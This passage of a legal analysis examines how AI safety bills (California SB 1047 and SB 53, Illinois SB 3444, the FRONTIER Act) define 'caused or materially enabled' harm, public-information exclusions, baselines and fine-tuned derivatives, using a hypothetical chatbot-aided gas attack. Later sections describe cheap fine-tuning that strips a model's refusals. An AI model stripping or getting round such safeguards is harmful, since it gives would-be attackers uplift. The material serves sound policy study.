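The aiding-and-abetting cases do not provide a usable measure of how much help is substantial, because the Court weighs the amount of help together with the helper's knowledge, and more of one can make up for less of the other. In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), the appeals court decision on which *Taamneh* relies, a burglar killed a man during a break-in. The court held the burglar's partner liable for the death, although she had only kept his books, typed his letters and done other office work. That was enough because she had done it for years and must have known that he was doing something criminal. If the same work by a chatbot counted as material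 help, the bill would apply to nearly every capable model.

A California court would probably have settled on something close to the substantial factor test. It is the state's usual rule, it disregards the translated label, and it does not let two developers avoid liability by blaming each other. The supporters' summary supports the but-for reading, but California courts give little weight to advocates' papers unless the legislators as a body had seen them. Section 7 of the bill, which required courts to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes," gives some support to the looser British test, but such an instruction tends to settle close cases and seldom replaces a state's ordinary rule of causation.

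### Harms the developer did not enable

In August 2024 the Legislature added an exclusion for harms not "caused or materially enabled by the developer's creation, storage, use, or release" of a model or derivative. The definition of critical harm already required a link between the model and the harm, and the exclusion added a requirement that the harm be linked to the developer's own actions.

The sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explains that the amendment was meant to make clear that the bill did not override the "background standard" of ordinary tort law. Calvin gave the example of a bad actor who modifies a safe model until it is highly dangerous. If the bad actor could have built a dangerous model from scratch just as easily, and the original model did not help, tort law would not treat the original model's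 developer as having caused or materially enabled the harm.

That standard long predates the bill. Section 1714 of California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill," and the Senate Judiciary Committee listed it as existing law in its analysis of the bill. The bill left claims under that section in place, since its duties were "cumulative" with those under other laws.

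Tort law does not use the phrase "materially enabled," though, and the supporters' two documents explain it differently. Calvin's example is about a model that gave no help at all, while the summary's question is whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. In the case of the man who saved two weeks of trial and error, Calvin's example does not clear the chatbot's developer, because the chatbot helped him, but the summary's question does clear the developer, because the attack would have gone ahead on the same day without the chatbot.

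The exclusion has little effect on an unmodified model, because any harm that the model materially enables can be traced to its creation. It matters when somebody else has changed the model, as in Calvin's example, because the developer can then argue that the dangerous ability came entirely from the changes.

The exclusion also does not require that the developer did anything wrong. The word "storage" would connect a developer to an attack by thieves who copied the model from its servers, even if the developer had never released the model and had excellent security. The deaths from that attack would then be a critical harm, but the developer would not have violated the bill. An ordinary negligence suit is narrower in this respect because the plaintiff has to show that the developer's carelessness led to the injury.

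The exclusion also brought back the problem of the two fires, which the early drafts had avoided, because it refers to "the developer's" conduct and so applies to one company at a time. If two companies' chatbots gave the man the same step, a strict but-for test would exclude the attack for each company, and sixty deaths that both models helped cause would not be a critical harm for either. This is another reason to prefer the substantial factor test, which counts both contributions.

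### Whether the phrase was too vague or too broad

Critics of SB 1047 complained that its causal wording was unclear to developers and would make them answerable for anything people did with a general-purpose tool. The California Chamber of Commerce, in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted, argued that liability should rest with "the user who intended to do harm," because a developer cannot foresee or block every use of a model. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, made much the same argument in a June 2024 letter, as did the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li in an article for *Fortune* that August.

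Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, compared AI models to electric motors. The same motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argued that if the manufacturer were liable for every harmful use, it would have to close down or make motors too weak to be very useful.

These critics wrote before the August amendments, when the bill's wording was only "enabled." Opponents still called the bill too vague after the change, according to SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics*. A reader of the *Guide to SB 1047*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, suspected that the bill would outlaw any model that could write a good computer virus, or materially enable someone to write one, if users could get around the model's safeguards.

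The bill's defenders replied that its standards were familiar. In their summary, supporters call "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk" extremely common legal terms and point out that developers could already be sued for carelessness. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* answers researchers at Caltech and others who believed that developers would have to prove every possible use of a model safe. Even the earlier version they criticized required only "reasonable assurance." In a hearing transcript published by CalMatters, Senator Wiener said that developers were to look for "a concrete risk" of catastrophe, not a remote or theoretical one.

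The complaint about general-purpose tools is partly right, because neither the word "enabled" nor a but-for test excludes such tools. The man's laboratory could not have produced the gas without electricity, so the electricity supply is a but-for cause of sixty deaths. Nobody sues the power company, because it was not careless in supplying him.

SB 1047 was similarly limited, since its release rule applied only to unreasonable risks. Ng's motor manufacturer would have had little to fear from a law like this, because selling a motor hardly changes anyone's chances of building a guided bomb. The virus in the LessWrong reader's example would have counted only as part of a catastrophe. The reader was right, however, that the bill might have blocked the release of a model that could help with a catastrophic attack and had easily bypassed safeguards, but preventing such releases was the bill's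 purpose.

The duty to assess a model's capabilities before release had no such filter. A broad reading of the phrase would have made this assessment longer and more expensive, even for a company with little risk of a penalty.

The charge of vagueness is harder to answer. In their replies, the defenders explain how careful a developer had to be and how certain of its results, but not how much a model had to help. Wiener's distinction between concrete and remote risks is about how likely a catastrophe is, and a catastrophe can be quite likely even if the model would contribute little to it. Unlike "reasonable care," "materially enabled" is not a familiar term.

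Even well-informed readers mixed up the bill's causal tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* states that the Attorney General could fine a careless developer if its violation "causes or materially enables critical harms." But the penalty clause did not contain "materially enables" or require a critical harm.

Developers would also have had to interpret the phrase themselves rather than wait for a court to do so. Each year the chief technology officer, or somebody more senior, would have had to sign a statement assessing the critical harms that the company's models might reasonably "cause or materially enable." The state's Government Operations Agency could have issued more specific guidance on developers' duties, possibly with examples, but developers would only have had to consider it, not follow it.

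How much this uncertainty would have mattered depends on the model. Every reading except the aiding-and-abetting one leads to the same answer for a model that gives an amateur the one step he could never find alone, and for a model that is no help at all. The readings lead to different answers for models that save an attacker time or money, or that give him what another model would also have given him. The developer of such a model could have chosen a sensible interpretation, written it down and tested against it. This would have been good evidence of reasonable care, but the developer could not have been sure that a court would agree with the interpretation.

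### The same phrase as a shield in Illinois

Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, on February 4, 2026. Its definition of critical harm includes the phrase "caused or materially enabled by a frontier model," which is similar to the wording in SB 1047. However, SB 1047 used the definition to identify harms a developer had to prevent, while SB 3444 uses it to identify harms a developer cannot be sued for.

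Under section 10, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and if it published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a transparency report at release. The developer does not have to publish either document for a model that it does not expect to differ materially from one it has already evaluated in a similar way. A developer that has a similar protocol can also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a U.S. federal agency.

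SB 3444 defines a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused in one of two ways. The first is a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is conduct by a model that would be a crime and that occurs with "no meaningful human intervention." Under the text, a weapon must cause losses on that scale, although some news reports treated its creation as enough. The bill does not list cyberattacks separately, so victims could still sue if a person directed the attack.

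In a law that shields developers from liability, a broad causal phrase benefits the developer. If the definition covered only harms that a model "caused," in the narrow sense of doing the damage itself, the families of people killed in a gas attack could still sue the company whose chatbot had helped the attacker. The words "materially enabled" extend the immunity to those suits. SB 3444 also lacks SB 1047's exclusions, including the one for publicly available information. Those exclusions would have narrowed developers' duties in California, so leaving them out in Illinois
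 enlarges the class of harms for which developers are immune.

The effect depends more on "enabled" than on "materially." To win an ordinary negligence suit, the families would have to prove that the developer's carelessness was a real cause of the deaths, and that proof would nearly always show that the model had materially enabled the deaths. If they argued that the model had hardly helped, to avoid the shield, they would defeat their own claim. Reading "materially" to include slighter help would therefore mostly extend the shield to suits that would fail anyway.

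The threshold produces an odd result. If the attack at the railway station kills 60 people and seriously injures 39, the families can sue as usual. With one more serious injury, the total reaches 100 and the developer is immune, provided it meets the conditions. A developer that tested its model carelessly and missed the danger would be liable for the smaller attack but not for the larger one.

The condition about fault is also narrower than the definition of the harm. The definition includes harms that a model caused or materially enabled, but the developer loses its protection only if it intentionally or recklessly *caused* them. If a company learns from its own tests that its model supplies the missing step in an attack, and releases it without safeguards, the company is very likely reckless. Its lawyers could still argue that it only enabled the attack and that the attacker caused it,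 because the drafters used both verbs in the definition and only one in the condition. A court might well reply that "cause" has its ordinary tort meaning here, which can include reckless help to a criminal. But the argument is serious, and the drafters could have prevented it by adding "or materially enable" to the condition.

OpenAI supported SB 3444. Its spokesperson Jamie Radice said that approaches like this reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified for the company, argued for a federal framework rather than a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements." The bill would have lapsed once Congress passed overlapping rules.

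Anthropic opposed the bill. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Cesar Fernandez, who handles the company's relations with state governments, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card." Two law professors also criticized the bill in the article. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that the law does not usually consider a company's state of mind when its activities are highly dangerous, and that intent would be very hard to prove in a case about AI. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get nearly total protection in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement.

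Weil's criticism is convincing. SB 3444 specifies which topics a protocol must cover, but not how safe a model has to be. A company could publish a poor protocol, follow it and keep its immunity, unless its conduct was reckless. There is a case for some protection, since one judgment over a mass-casualty attack could bankrupt a developer that had been only slightly careless. But a cap on damages would deal with that problem while still allowing victims some compensation.

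The bill never got out of committee. The Senate extended its deadline three times and sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026). Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6. It requires leading developers to undergo annual outside audits, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). OpenAI endorsed that bill too, calling it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws," according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

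## Publicly available information and the baseline for comparison

A chatbot that recites a chemistry textbook tells an attacker only what he could have read in a library. SB 1047 and the laws that followed it address this with a public-information exclusion, a clause that leaves out harm or risk coming from information available elsewhere. In SB 1047, the exclusion replaced a comparison with a world without covered models. That comparison depended on how hard the attack would have been without the model, whereas the exclusion depends only on whether the information was available.

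### The wording of the exclusions

The June 2024 version of the clause covered any information that was "otherwise publicly accessible." The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which proposed it, saw two weaknesses. It would in effect give AI models the protection of Section 230, the federal law that generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. It also did not account for information that was online only because another advanced AI had produced it. The Legislature narrowed the clause in August, and the final wording is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

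SB 53 words its exclusion differently, as shown in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, lists this exclusion among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The U.S. House of Representatives' July text of the FRONTIER Act bill repeats SB 53's exclusion. It also limits the part of its definition about help with weapons to assistance "that is not publicly available."

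| | SB 1047 exclusion | SB 53 exclusion | FRONTIER Act weapons item |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the clause removes | "Harms caused or materially enabled by information" that the model outputs | A "foreseeable and material risk" from information that the model outputs | Assistance with a weapon |
| How available it must be | "reasonably publicly accessible" | "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" | "publicly available" |
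| Available to whom | "an ordinary person" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Available from where | "sources other than a covered model or covered model derivative" | "a source other than a foundation model" | Not stated |

New York and Illinois copied SB 53's exclusion word for word in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a bill to replace the state's first version, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text of SB 315 before its final passage. Both states kept an exclusion of this kind in their laws, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summaries, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

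SB 1047's clause, read literally, excludes too much. In the railway station case, nearly all of the chatbot's answers repeated textbook material. If those answers together materially enabled the attack, then the sixty deaths are harms "materially enabled by" public information, and the clause excludes them even though one crucial answer was not public. A court would surely have avoided this result, but only by departing from the literal wording. SB 53 avoids the problem by excluding only the risk *from* the public information, so the risk from the unpublished answer still counts.

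The two exclusions also use different tests for availability. SB 1047's test depends on who could get the information, while SB 53's depends on how closely a public source resembles the model's output.

Suppose a model repeats, almost word for word, a paper from a journal that only specialists know. SB 53 excludes the risk because the information is public in nearly the same form. SB 1047 might not, because an ordinary person could not reasonably be expected to find the paper. Now suppose a model arranges scattered facts from ten popular web pages into a single set of instructions. SB 1047 probably excludes the harm, since an ordinary person could find and read all ten pages. SB 53 probably doesn't exclude the risk. A court might accept the ten pages as "a source," because courts usually read the singular to include the plural, but scattered facts are not similar in form to a set of instructions.

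### Available information and achievable harm

Whether information is public and whether it gives an attacker much counterfactual uplift are separate questions. All four combinations can occur:

| | Small uplift | Large uplift |
|---|---|---|
| **Information is public** | The chatbot translates the label on a drum of chemicals. | The chatbot patiently works through public textbooks with the man and explains why his attempts keep failing. |
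| **Information is not public** | The chatbot invents a new way to make a poison that is no easier than the known ways. | The chatbot supplies a step that no public source describes and that he would not have found alone. |

Every version of the law covers the unpublished step, and none covers the translated label. The exclusion for publicly available information does not apply to the newly invented poison, but the model's developer can still argue that the model contributed nothing material because the man could have used a known method.

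The patient tutor is the difficult case. Every fact in its answers may come from a textbook that anyone can buy, so the developer can claim that all the information is public. But the man already had the textbook and had failed twice. He needed somebody to work out from his account which of dozens of possible problems had occurred. No public source contains that diagnosis, because nobody else has written about his failed attempts.

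The exclusion applies, despite the large uplift, if "information" means the underlying facts, but not if it means the model's answer. SB 53's wording favors the second reading, because a two-line diagnosis is not "substantially similar" in form to a textbook that covers everything that might go wrong. SB 1047's wording is more open to argument, because an ordinary person can buy the textbook but may not reasonably be able to get the diagnosis from it.

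The FRONTIER Act's weapons item fits the tutor example better than either exclusion does, because it is about assistance rather than information. Months of one-to-one help with a chemical weapon are not publicly available, even if every fact involved is. The developer might reply that anyone can hire a chemistry tutor, but a human tutor would probably become suspicious at some point, and few would help if they knew the purpose. However, the bill also contains SB 53's exclusion, so the developer could still argue that the facts were public.

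The choice between these readings affects how a developer tests a model. If the facts matter, a tester can search online for each sentence of the model's answers, and the tutor will pass. If the answers matter instead, the tester has to give beginners a harmless task of similar difficulty and see whether the model helps them complete it. The second test is slower and more expensive but much more likely to reveal the danger.

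The exclusions do not cover harm caused by a model's own actions. Suppose a model breaks into a power company's network on its own and shuts down the grid, using only techniques from a public manual. The exclusions do not help its developer, because the damage comes from what the model did, not from information it gave somebody.

Computer code can fall on either side of this line. If a chatbot prints a well-known piece of attack software and a user runs it, the developer can point out that the software was already public. If the model runs the same software without being asked, the developer has no such defense, even though the damage is identical. The difference is that public software does no damage until it is used, and in the second case the model initiated that use.

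Some attacks would have been possible without the model even though the information was not public. If the man knew a corrupt chemist who would have told him the missing step for $5,000, he may not have needed the chatbot. That would matter under a but-for test, but the exclusion would still not cover the step, because a chemist's private advice is not publicly accessible. The developer would have to rely on the main causal phrase instead.

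### The virology papers and the "ordinary person"

The August 2024 amendments added the words "by an ordinary person" to SB 1047. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that information would be excluded only if it could reasonably be accessed by ordinary people, "not only by people with highly specialized skills." Its example of harm that would still count is "the expert synthesis of obscure virology papers to assemble and release a bioweapon."

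Under the June wording, a developer could have argued that such an attack was excluded, because each paper was in a journal that anyone could order from a library. But an amateur would have had to find the right papers among many thousands, understand them, judge which results to trust where they disagreed, and fill in what they left out because their readers already knew it. A model that does this for him supplies the part of the work that would otherwise take years of training. The August wording was meant to keep the developer responsible for that help.

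The text expresses this less clearly than the sponsors' explanation. It requires that an ordinary person be able to access the information, not understand it, and an ordinary person can download a virology paper. The sponsors have a better argument, which is that the model outputs a synthesis not found in any of the papers. This argument does not depend on the word "ordinary," and it is even stronger under SB 53, California's newer law, because no public source has the synthesis in a similar form. SB 53 therefore probably reaches the sponsors' result in their own example, although it dropped their phrase.

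Some critics thought that "ordinary person" was too low a baseline. They argued that experts already know how to write computer viruses and handle dangerous pathogens, so a model that only does what an expert can do adds nothing new. They wanted the exclusion to cover anything a human expert could have provided. They also saw a double standard, since nobody would hold a brilliant science teacher with a popular video channel responsible if one viewer in ten million turned out to be a terrorist.

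Very few people have the skill to cause a catastrophe, and very few want to, so hardly anyone has both the skill and the desire. Suppose a country has 5,000 virologists and 50 million people who use chatbots, and that one person in a million in each group would release a dangerous virus if they could. The expected number of willing attackers is 0.005 among the virologists and 50 among the chatbot users. Most of those 50 would still lack equipment or give up. But if the law takes an expert's abilities as its baseline, a model that gave all 50 a virologist's skills would count as making no difference.

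This reply is convincing for pathogens but weaker for cyberattacks, because the same model can help the owners of vulnerable software find and fix the flaws first, whereas nobody can make people immune to a pathogen in a week. The comparison with the video teacher is also less damaging than it seems. The teacher gives every viewer the same lesson without knowing who is watching, while a chatbot answers one person's questions and can often detect where they are leading. The police would at least question a human tutor who had spent weeks answering the man's questions.

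Other critics feared that courts would borrow the "ordinary person" from negligence law, who is assumed to know little beyond common facts, such as that ice is slippery. This misreads the clause, which concerns what an ordinary person can access rather than what he already knows. An ordinary person can find a great deal with a search engine, and even more with a small AI model to explain the difficult parts. SB 1047 would have allowed the comparison to include such a model.

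### Which AI models belong in the baseline

The baseline is the tools and information that the law assumes people have without the model. It clearly includes libraries and search engines, but whether it should include other AI models is less certain.

SB 1047 excluded covered models and their derivatives as public sources of information, but allowed all other models. A free chatbot below the bill's computing and cost thresholds therefore counted as a public source. If it could explain virology papers to an ordinary person, the developer of a covered model could argue that the explanation was already publicly accessible.

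This baseline would have risen over time. From 2027 the state could have changed the computing threshold, but it could have adjusted the $100 million threshold only for inflation. As training became cheaper, developers could have built increasingly capable models for less than that. Each of those models would have fallen outside the bill, and would also have made more information "publicly accessible" when judging the models the bill still covered.

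SB 53 leaves every foundation model out of the baseline, whatever its size or cost. The law defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, which describes practically every chatbot. Specialized software stays in the baseline. For example, a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins is probably not a foundation model, so its published results count as public information even if they are dangerous.

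| Where else the information is available | Counts as public under SB 1047's exclusion | Counts as public under SB 53's exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A textbook or ordinary website | Yes, if an ordinary person could reasonably get it | Yes, if the form is substantially similar |
| A small free chatbot | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| A rival's model that cost $200 million to train | No, if it exceeds the computing threshold | No |
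| A specialized protein program | Yes, on the same condition | Probably |

Search engines that write their own summaries fall between these categories. Under SB 53, the pages a search engine links to are public sources, but a summary written by a foundation model is not. A developer who wants to rely on the exclusion should therefore cite the pages and check that they contain what the summary attributes to them.

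### Marginal risk and the ratchet

The public-information exclusions reflect the idea of marginal risk, which was influential in the debate over open models, whose weights anyone can download. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that policymakers should consider the risk a model adds beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. They proposed that analysts first describe a specific threat, then assess the existing risk and defenses, and then look for evidence that open models increase that risk. They concluded that research at the time was too limited to show how much open models added to threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

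SB 1047's supporters used the same language. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes the exclusion as leaving only "marginal risks, not bioweapon cookbooks that are easily googleable."

The argument has held up well as a rule about evidence. A test in which a chatbot helps a beginner plan an attack proves little unless other beginners try the same thing with only the internet. But the finding that the evidence was thin dates from early 2024. In May 2025, Anthropic reported a trial of this kind with its Claude Opus 4 model. People who planned a mock attempt to acquire biological weapons with the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet.

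The choice of baseline is a more lasting problem. Kapoor and colleagues were mainly comparing open models with closed ones, so it made sense for them to count the closed models as already available. If a law counts existing models as already available whenever it assesses a new one, each release raises the baseline and makes the next release easier to excuse.

Suppose an attacker with only the web has a 2 percent chance of success, and each of ten successive models raises it by one percentage point. By the tenth model, his chance is 12 percent, six times what it was at the start. But the tenth developer can truthfully say that its model adds only one point to the 11 percent chance he had with the ninth, an increase of about 9 percent. Every developer can make a similar argument about its own release, so no regulator ever finds a model that made a large difference.

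The ratchet also lets the least careful company set the standard, because if one developer releases a dangerous model without safeguards, all of its competitors can release equally dangerous models and cite the first as the baseline. In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions are sensible, but the policy still made OpenAI's precautions depend partly on what its rivals did.

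SB 53's exclusion prevents the ratchet by keeping all foundation models out of the baseline. In the example, a developer always has to compare its model with the 2 percent baseline, so the comparison shows how dangerous the tenth model is. SB 1047 would have prevented the ratchet among the largest models but allowed it to continue through smaller ones.

A serious counterargument is that if a model that supplies the missing step is already publicly available, blocking that step in a second model may save very few lives, while honest users lose whatever the safeguards block. The argument is strongest when the first model is open, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. The developer of a closed model can still fix or withdraw it, so it would be odd to let every rival rely on a flaw that might be fixed within a week.

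How much a strict baseline burdens developers depends on what the law requires. SB 53 mostly requires them to assess catastrophic risks, publish how they manage those risks and follow their own published framework. Under that law, a strict baseline makes a developer examine and describe a danger that may also exist elsewhere, which seems reasonable. A strict baseline would have mattered more under SB 1047, which would have barred releases with an unreasonable risk. Even then, a developer could have argued that a risk was reasonable because a rival's model already offered the same help.

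The FRONTIER Act bill may bring the ratchet back by accident. Like SB 53's, its exclusion does not count foundation models as public sources. But its weapons item covers only assistance "that is not publicly available", without specifying a source. If a rival's free chatbot gives the same help, that help is publicly available in the ordinary sense, so the risk would fall outside the weapons item and the developer would not need the exclusion.

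Taken literally, the phrase would also mean that no released chatbot could ever meet the definition by helping with a weapon, because once a company releases a chatbot to everyone, the chatbot's own assistance is publicly available. A court would reject this, most likely by reading the phrase as "not *otherwise* publicly available." It is harder to predict how a court would treat the rival's chatbot. One side would argue that the sponsors deliberately left foundation models out of the baseline a few lines later, so they cannot have meant to include them here. The other would argue that the sponsors knew how to exclude foundation models and chose not to do so here.

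The first argument is better, because under the second the words "other than a foundation model" would have almost no effect in weapons cases, where public information matters most. But the sponsors could remove the doubt by repeating those words in the weapons item. That would be worth doing, because if a rival's release takes a danger out of the definition, the bill's licensed outside organizations don't have to count that danger when they judge a developer's safeguards.

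### Model output on the open web

Suppose a user posts the chatbot's answer about the missing step on a public forum. A year later, another company releases a model that gives the same answer. The second company finds the forum post and claims the exclusion.

The answer depends on what "source" means. When a person finds a foundation model's output on a forum, the source could be either the forum or the model. The Assembly committee noticed this problem in June 2024. The Legislature then excluded covered models as sources but did not say what happens when somebody copies their output elsewhere, and SB 53 has the same gap.

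The wording supports the second company's reading. SB 53 refers to information that is "accessible" from a source, and people can access the answer from the forum without using any AI. This reading is also practical, because companies can search the web for information but often cannot find out who or what first wrote it.

The purpose of the clause weighs against the forum reading. Excluding foundation models from the baseline would achieve little if a single posted screenshot were enough to bring their output back in. Users post large amounts of model output, so under that reading each generation of models would gradually make the next one's answers public, and the ratchet would return. A company could even benefit from leaks by its own earlier model.

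A court could take a middle course and ask whether a person had done anything to the answer besides copying it. If a chemist tests the chatbot's suggestion, corrects it and publishes the result in a journal, the journal is fairly clearly a separate source. If a user pastes the answer into a forum, it is still the chatbot's answer. This distinction fits the clause's purpose quite well, but it would be hard to apply to the many web pages that people and models have written together.

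Reposting would also restore only part of the ratchet, because a forum post can make a single answer public but can't reproduce ongoing tutoring. The next attacker's attempts will fail for different reasons, so a posted diagnosis of someone else's mistake may be useless to him. The exclusion would therefore grow fastest for recipes and other fixed instructions, and much more slowly for the personal help that gives beginners the most uplift.

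Until a court or legislature settles the point, a cautious developer would rely on sources clearly written by humans, such as textbooks, patents and papers from before chatbots existed. If the only public sources for a dangerous answer are recent and anonymous, the developer should assume the exclusion may not protect it.

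## Fine-tuned copies and models combined with other software

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the model and change it. Suppose the chatbot in the railway station case refuses to help with chemical weapons, and its developer has published the weights. A hobbyist spends $200 on further training that stops the refusals, then posts the new version online. The man downloads it and gets his missing step. The developer built almost everything in that version, but the hobbyist removed the refusals that would have stopped the man, so lawmakers and courts have to decide which of them is legally responsible for the help he got.

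### What fine-tuning changes

SB 1047 defined fine-tuning as adjusting a trained model's weights "by exposing it to additional data." Developers do much of this themselves. In the first and most expensive stage of training, a model gains most of its knowledge by learning to predict text from an enormous collection. Fine-tuning then shapes how the model responds, including which requests it refuses. The knowledge mostly stays in place, so a model that refuses to discuss a poison may still contain everything it learned about it.

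Removing the refusals therefore doesn't require teaching the model any chemistry, which is why it can cost so little. If the model cost $100 million to train, $200 is one part in 500,000 of that.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of further training on gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights the company published in August 2025. They reported that this training could bring refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without lowering the model's general abilities. Adding new skill was harder, and the model's hacking scores barely moved when they tried to improve them.

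A cheap fine-tune is much more likely to uncover an ability that the developer built into the original model than to create a new one. This matters for causation because an ability the original model already had is that model's contribution, no matter who uncovered it.

### Four kinds of derivative

SB 1047 dealt with copies through the term "covered model derivative." In the final text, the California Legislature listed four kinds:

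- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy that someone has modified after training by means other than fine-tuning, for example by giving it access to new tools;
- a copy that someone has fine-tuned, within certain limits of computing power and cost;
- a copy that someone has combined with other software.

The definition of critical harm and the rule against dangerous releases covered derivatives as well as the original model. A developer that published its weights therefore had to consider what strangers might do with their copies. It couldn't use a license to pass its liability on to them, because the bill voided contract terms that shifted liability in exchange for access to a model. But it didn't need the ability to shut down their copies, since the shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control.

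If the fine-tuning was large enough, a fine-tuned copy became a covered model in its own right, and whoever fine-tuned it took on all the duties of its developer. Until 2027, the threshold was at least 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost of more than $10 million. A smaller fine-tune was supposed to remain a derivative, and the original developer was responsible for it. But the text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations *and* cost more than $10 million.

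| Fine-tune | New covered model? | Derivative, read literally? | Who answers for the copy as such |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200, very little computing | No | No, too cheap | Nobody |
| $12 million, 2 × 10^25 operations | No, too little computing | Yes | The original developer |
| $15 million, 4 × 10^25 operations | Yes | No, too much computing | The fine-tuner |
| $9 million, 4 × 10^25 operations | No, too cheap | No, too cheap and too much computing | Nobody |

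The $15 million case is the simplest, but even there the original developer might bear some responsibility. Zvi Mowshowitz's guide to the bill treats such a model as the fine-tuner's responsibility "rather than yours," but the bill required the original developer's safety protocol to address the possibility that someone would use its model to "create another covered model" in a way that might enable a critical harm. If the original model supplied the dangerous ability and the fine-tuner only improved its tone, both companies could have materially enabled the harm.

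According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a person who fine-tuned a model became a developer only if they reached the whole spending threshold alone. If one company spent $6 million on fine-tuning a model and another then spent $6 million more, neither became a developer. According to the overview, ordinary legal principles would stop people from deliberately splitting a large fine-tune among themselves.

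The thresholds also depended on facts the original developer might not know. A stranger who fine-tunes a downloaded model has no reason to tell its developer how much the work cost, or even that the new version exists.

### The gap in section 22602(f)(3)

Read literally, the bill made the original developer responsible for another party's $12 million fine-tune but not for a $200 one. This is backwards, because the cheaper version is far more likely to be the developer's own model with the safeguards removed.

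The gap would also have grown as computing prices fell. The bill measured cost at the average market price of cloud computing, and 3 × 10^25 operations cost $10 million when 10^18 operations cost about 33 cents. Below that price, any fine-tune that cost more than $10 million would have used more than 3 × 10^25 operations, so no fine-tuned copy would have been a derivative. Mowshowitz expected prices to fall that far by January 2027, when the state could have started to adjust the computing threshold. Cases like the $9 million one, which assumed a price of 22.5 cents, would then have been ordinary.

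The most likely explanation is a copying error. According to the California Legislature's committee analysis, the definition of a derivative in June 2024 had only the computing limit, so it included cheap fine-tunes. In August the Legislature added the $10 million condition to the rule for new covered models, where it sets a minimum size. It also put the same words into the definition of a derivative, where they exclude the small fine-tunes that the definition was meant to cover.

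The drafters' allies did not explain the second change, and apparently nobody had noticed the problem. The August overview presents the $10 million figure as protection for small fine-tuners, who would have no duties if they spent less, and mentions no minimum for derivatives. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines a derivative as any copy or "modified version" of a covered model. The law firm Covington's summary, *California Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2024), also lists fine-tuned models without a cost condition.

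A court could have repaired the clause in several ways, and the choice matters for the middle cases:

| Reading of the clause | $200 | $12 million, 2 × 10^25 | $9 million, 4 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Not a derivative | Derivative | Not a derivative |
| Ignore the cost condition, as in June | Derivative | Derivative | Not a derivative |
| Read "exceeds" as "does not exceed" | Derivative | Not a derivative | Not a derivative |
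| Any fine-tuned copy that isn't a new covered model | Derivative | Derivative | Derivative |

The last reading is the best. It leaves no copy without a responsible developer, and it matches both the supporters' summary and Mowshowitz's description, in which the original developer remains responsible for every fine-tune that falls short of either threshold. But it is also the furthest from the text. A court that wanted to stay closer to the text could rely on the fourth kind of derivative, because anyone who runs a model has to combine it with some other software. But the fourth kind would then cover every fine-tuned copy and make the third kind redundant.

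Even if it had not been corrected, the gap would have mattered less than it seems from the table. If the hobbyist's version helps the man gas the station, the original model has arguably enabled the attack too, because the hobbyist's version consists mostly of the original. The developer also had to describe how its tests dealt with "post-training modifications," a term that included fine-tuning of any size.

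The worst effect would probably have been on the public-information exclusion, which did not count covered models and their derivatives as public sources. A $200 copy that was neither a covered model nor a derivative would have counted as a public source. The developer could then have argued that the missing step was publicly accessible because anyone could get it from a stranger's version of the developer's own model.

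### What a developer owed for other people's changes

The California Legislature's March 2024 draft made the original developer responsible for much more. Its definition of hazardous capability included abilities that would appear only after outside experts modified the model. Before release, a developer that had not made the positive safety determination had to guard against people using its model to build a dangerous derivative, and had to place reasonable requirements on those who built derivatives.

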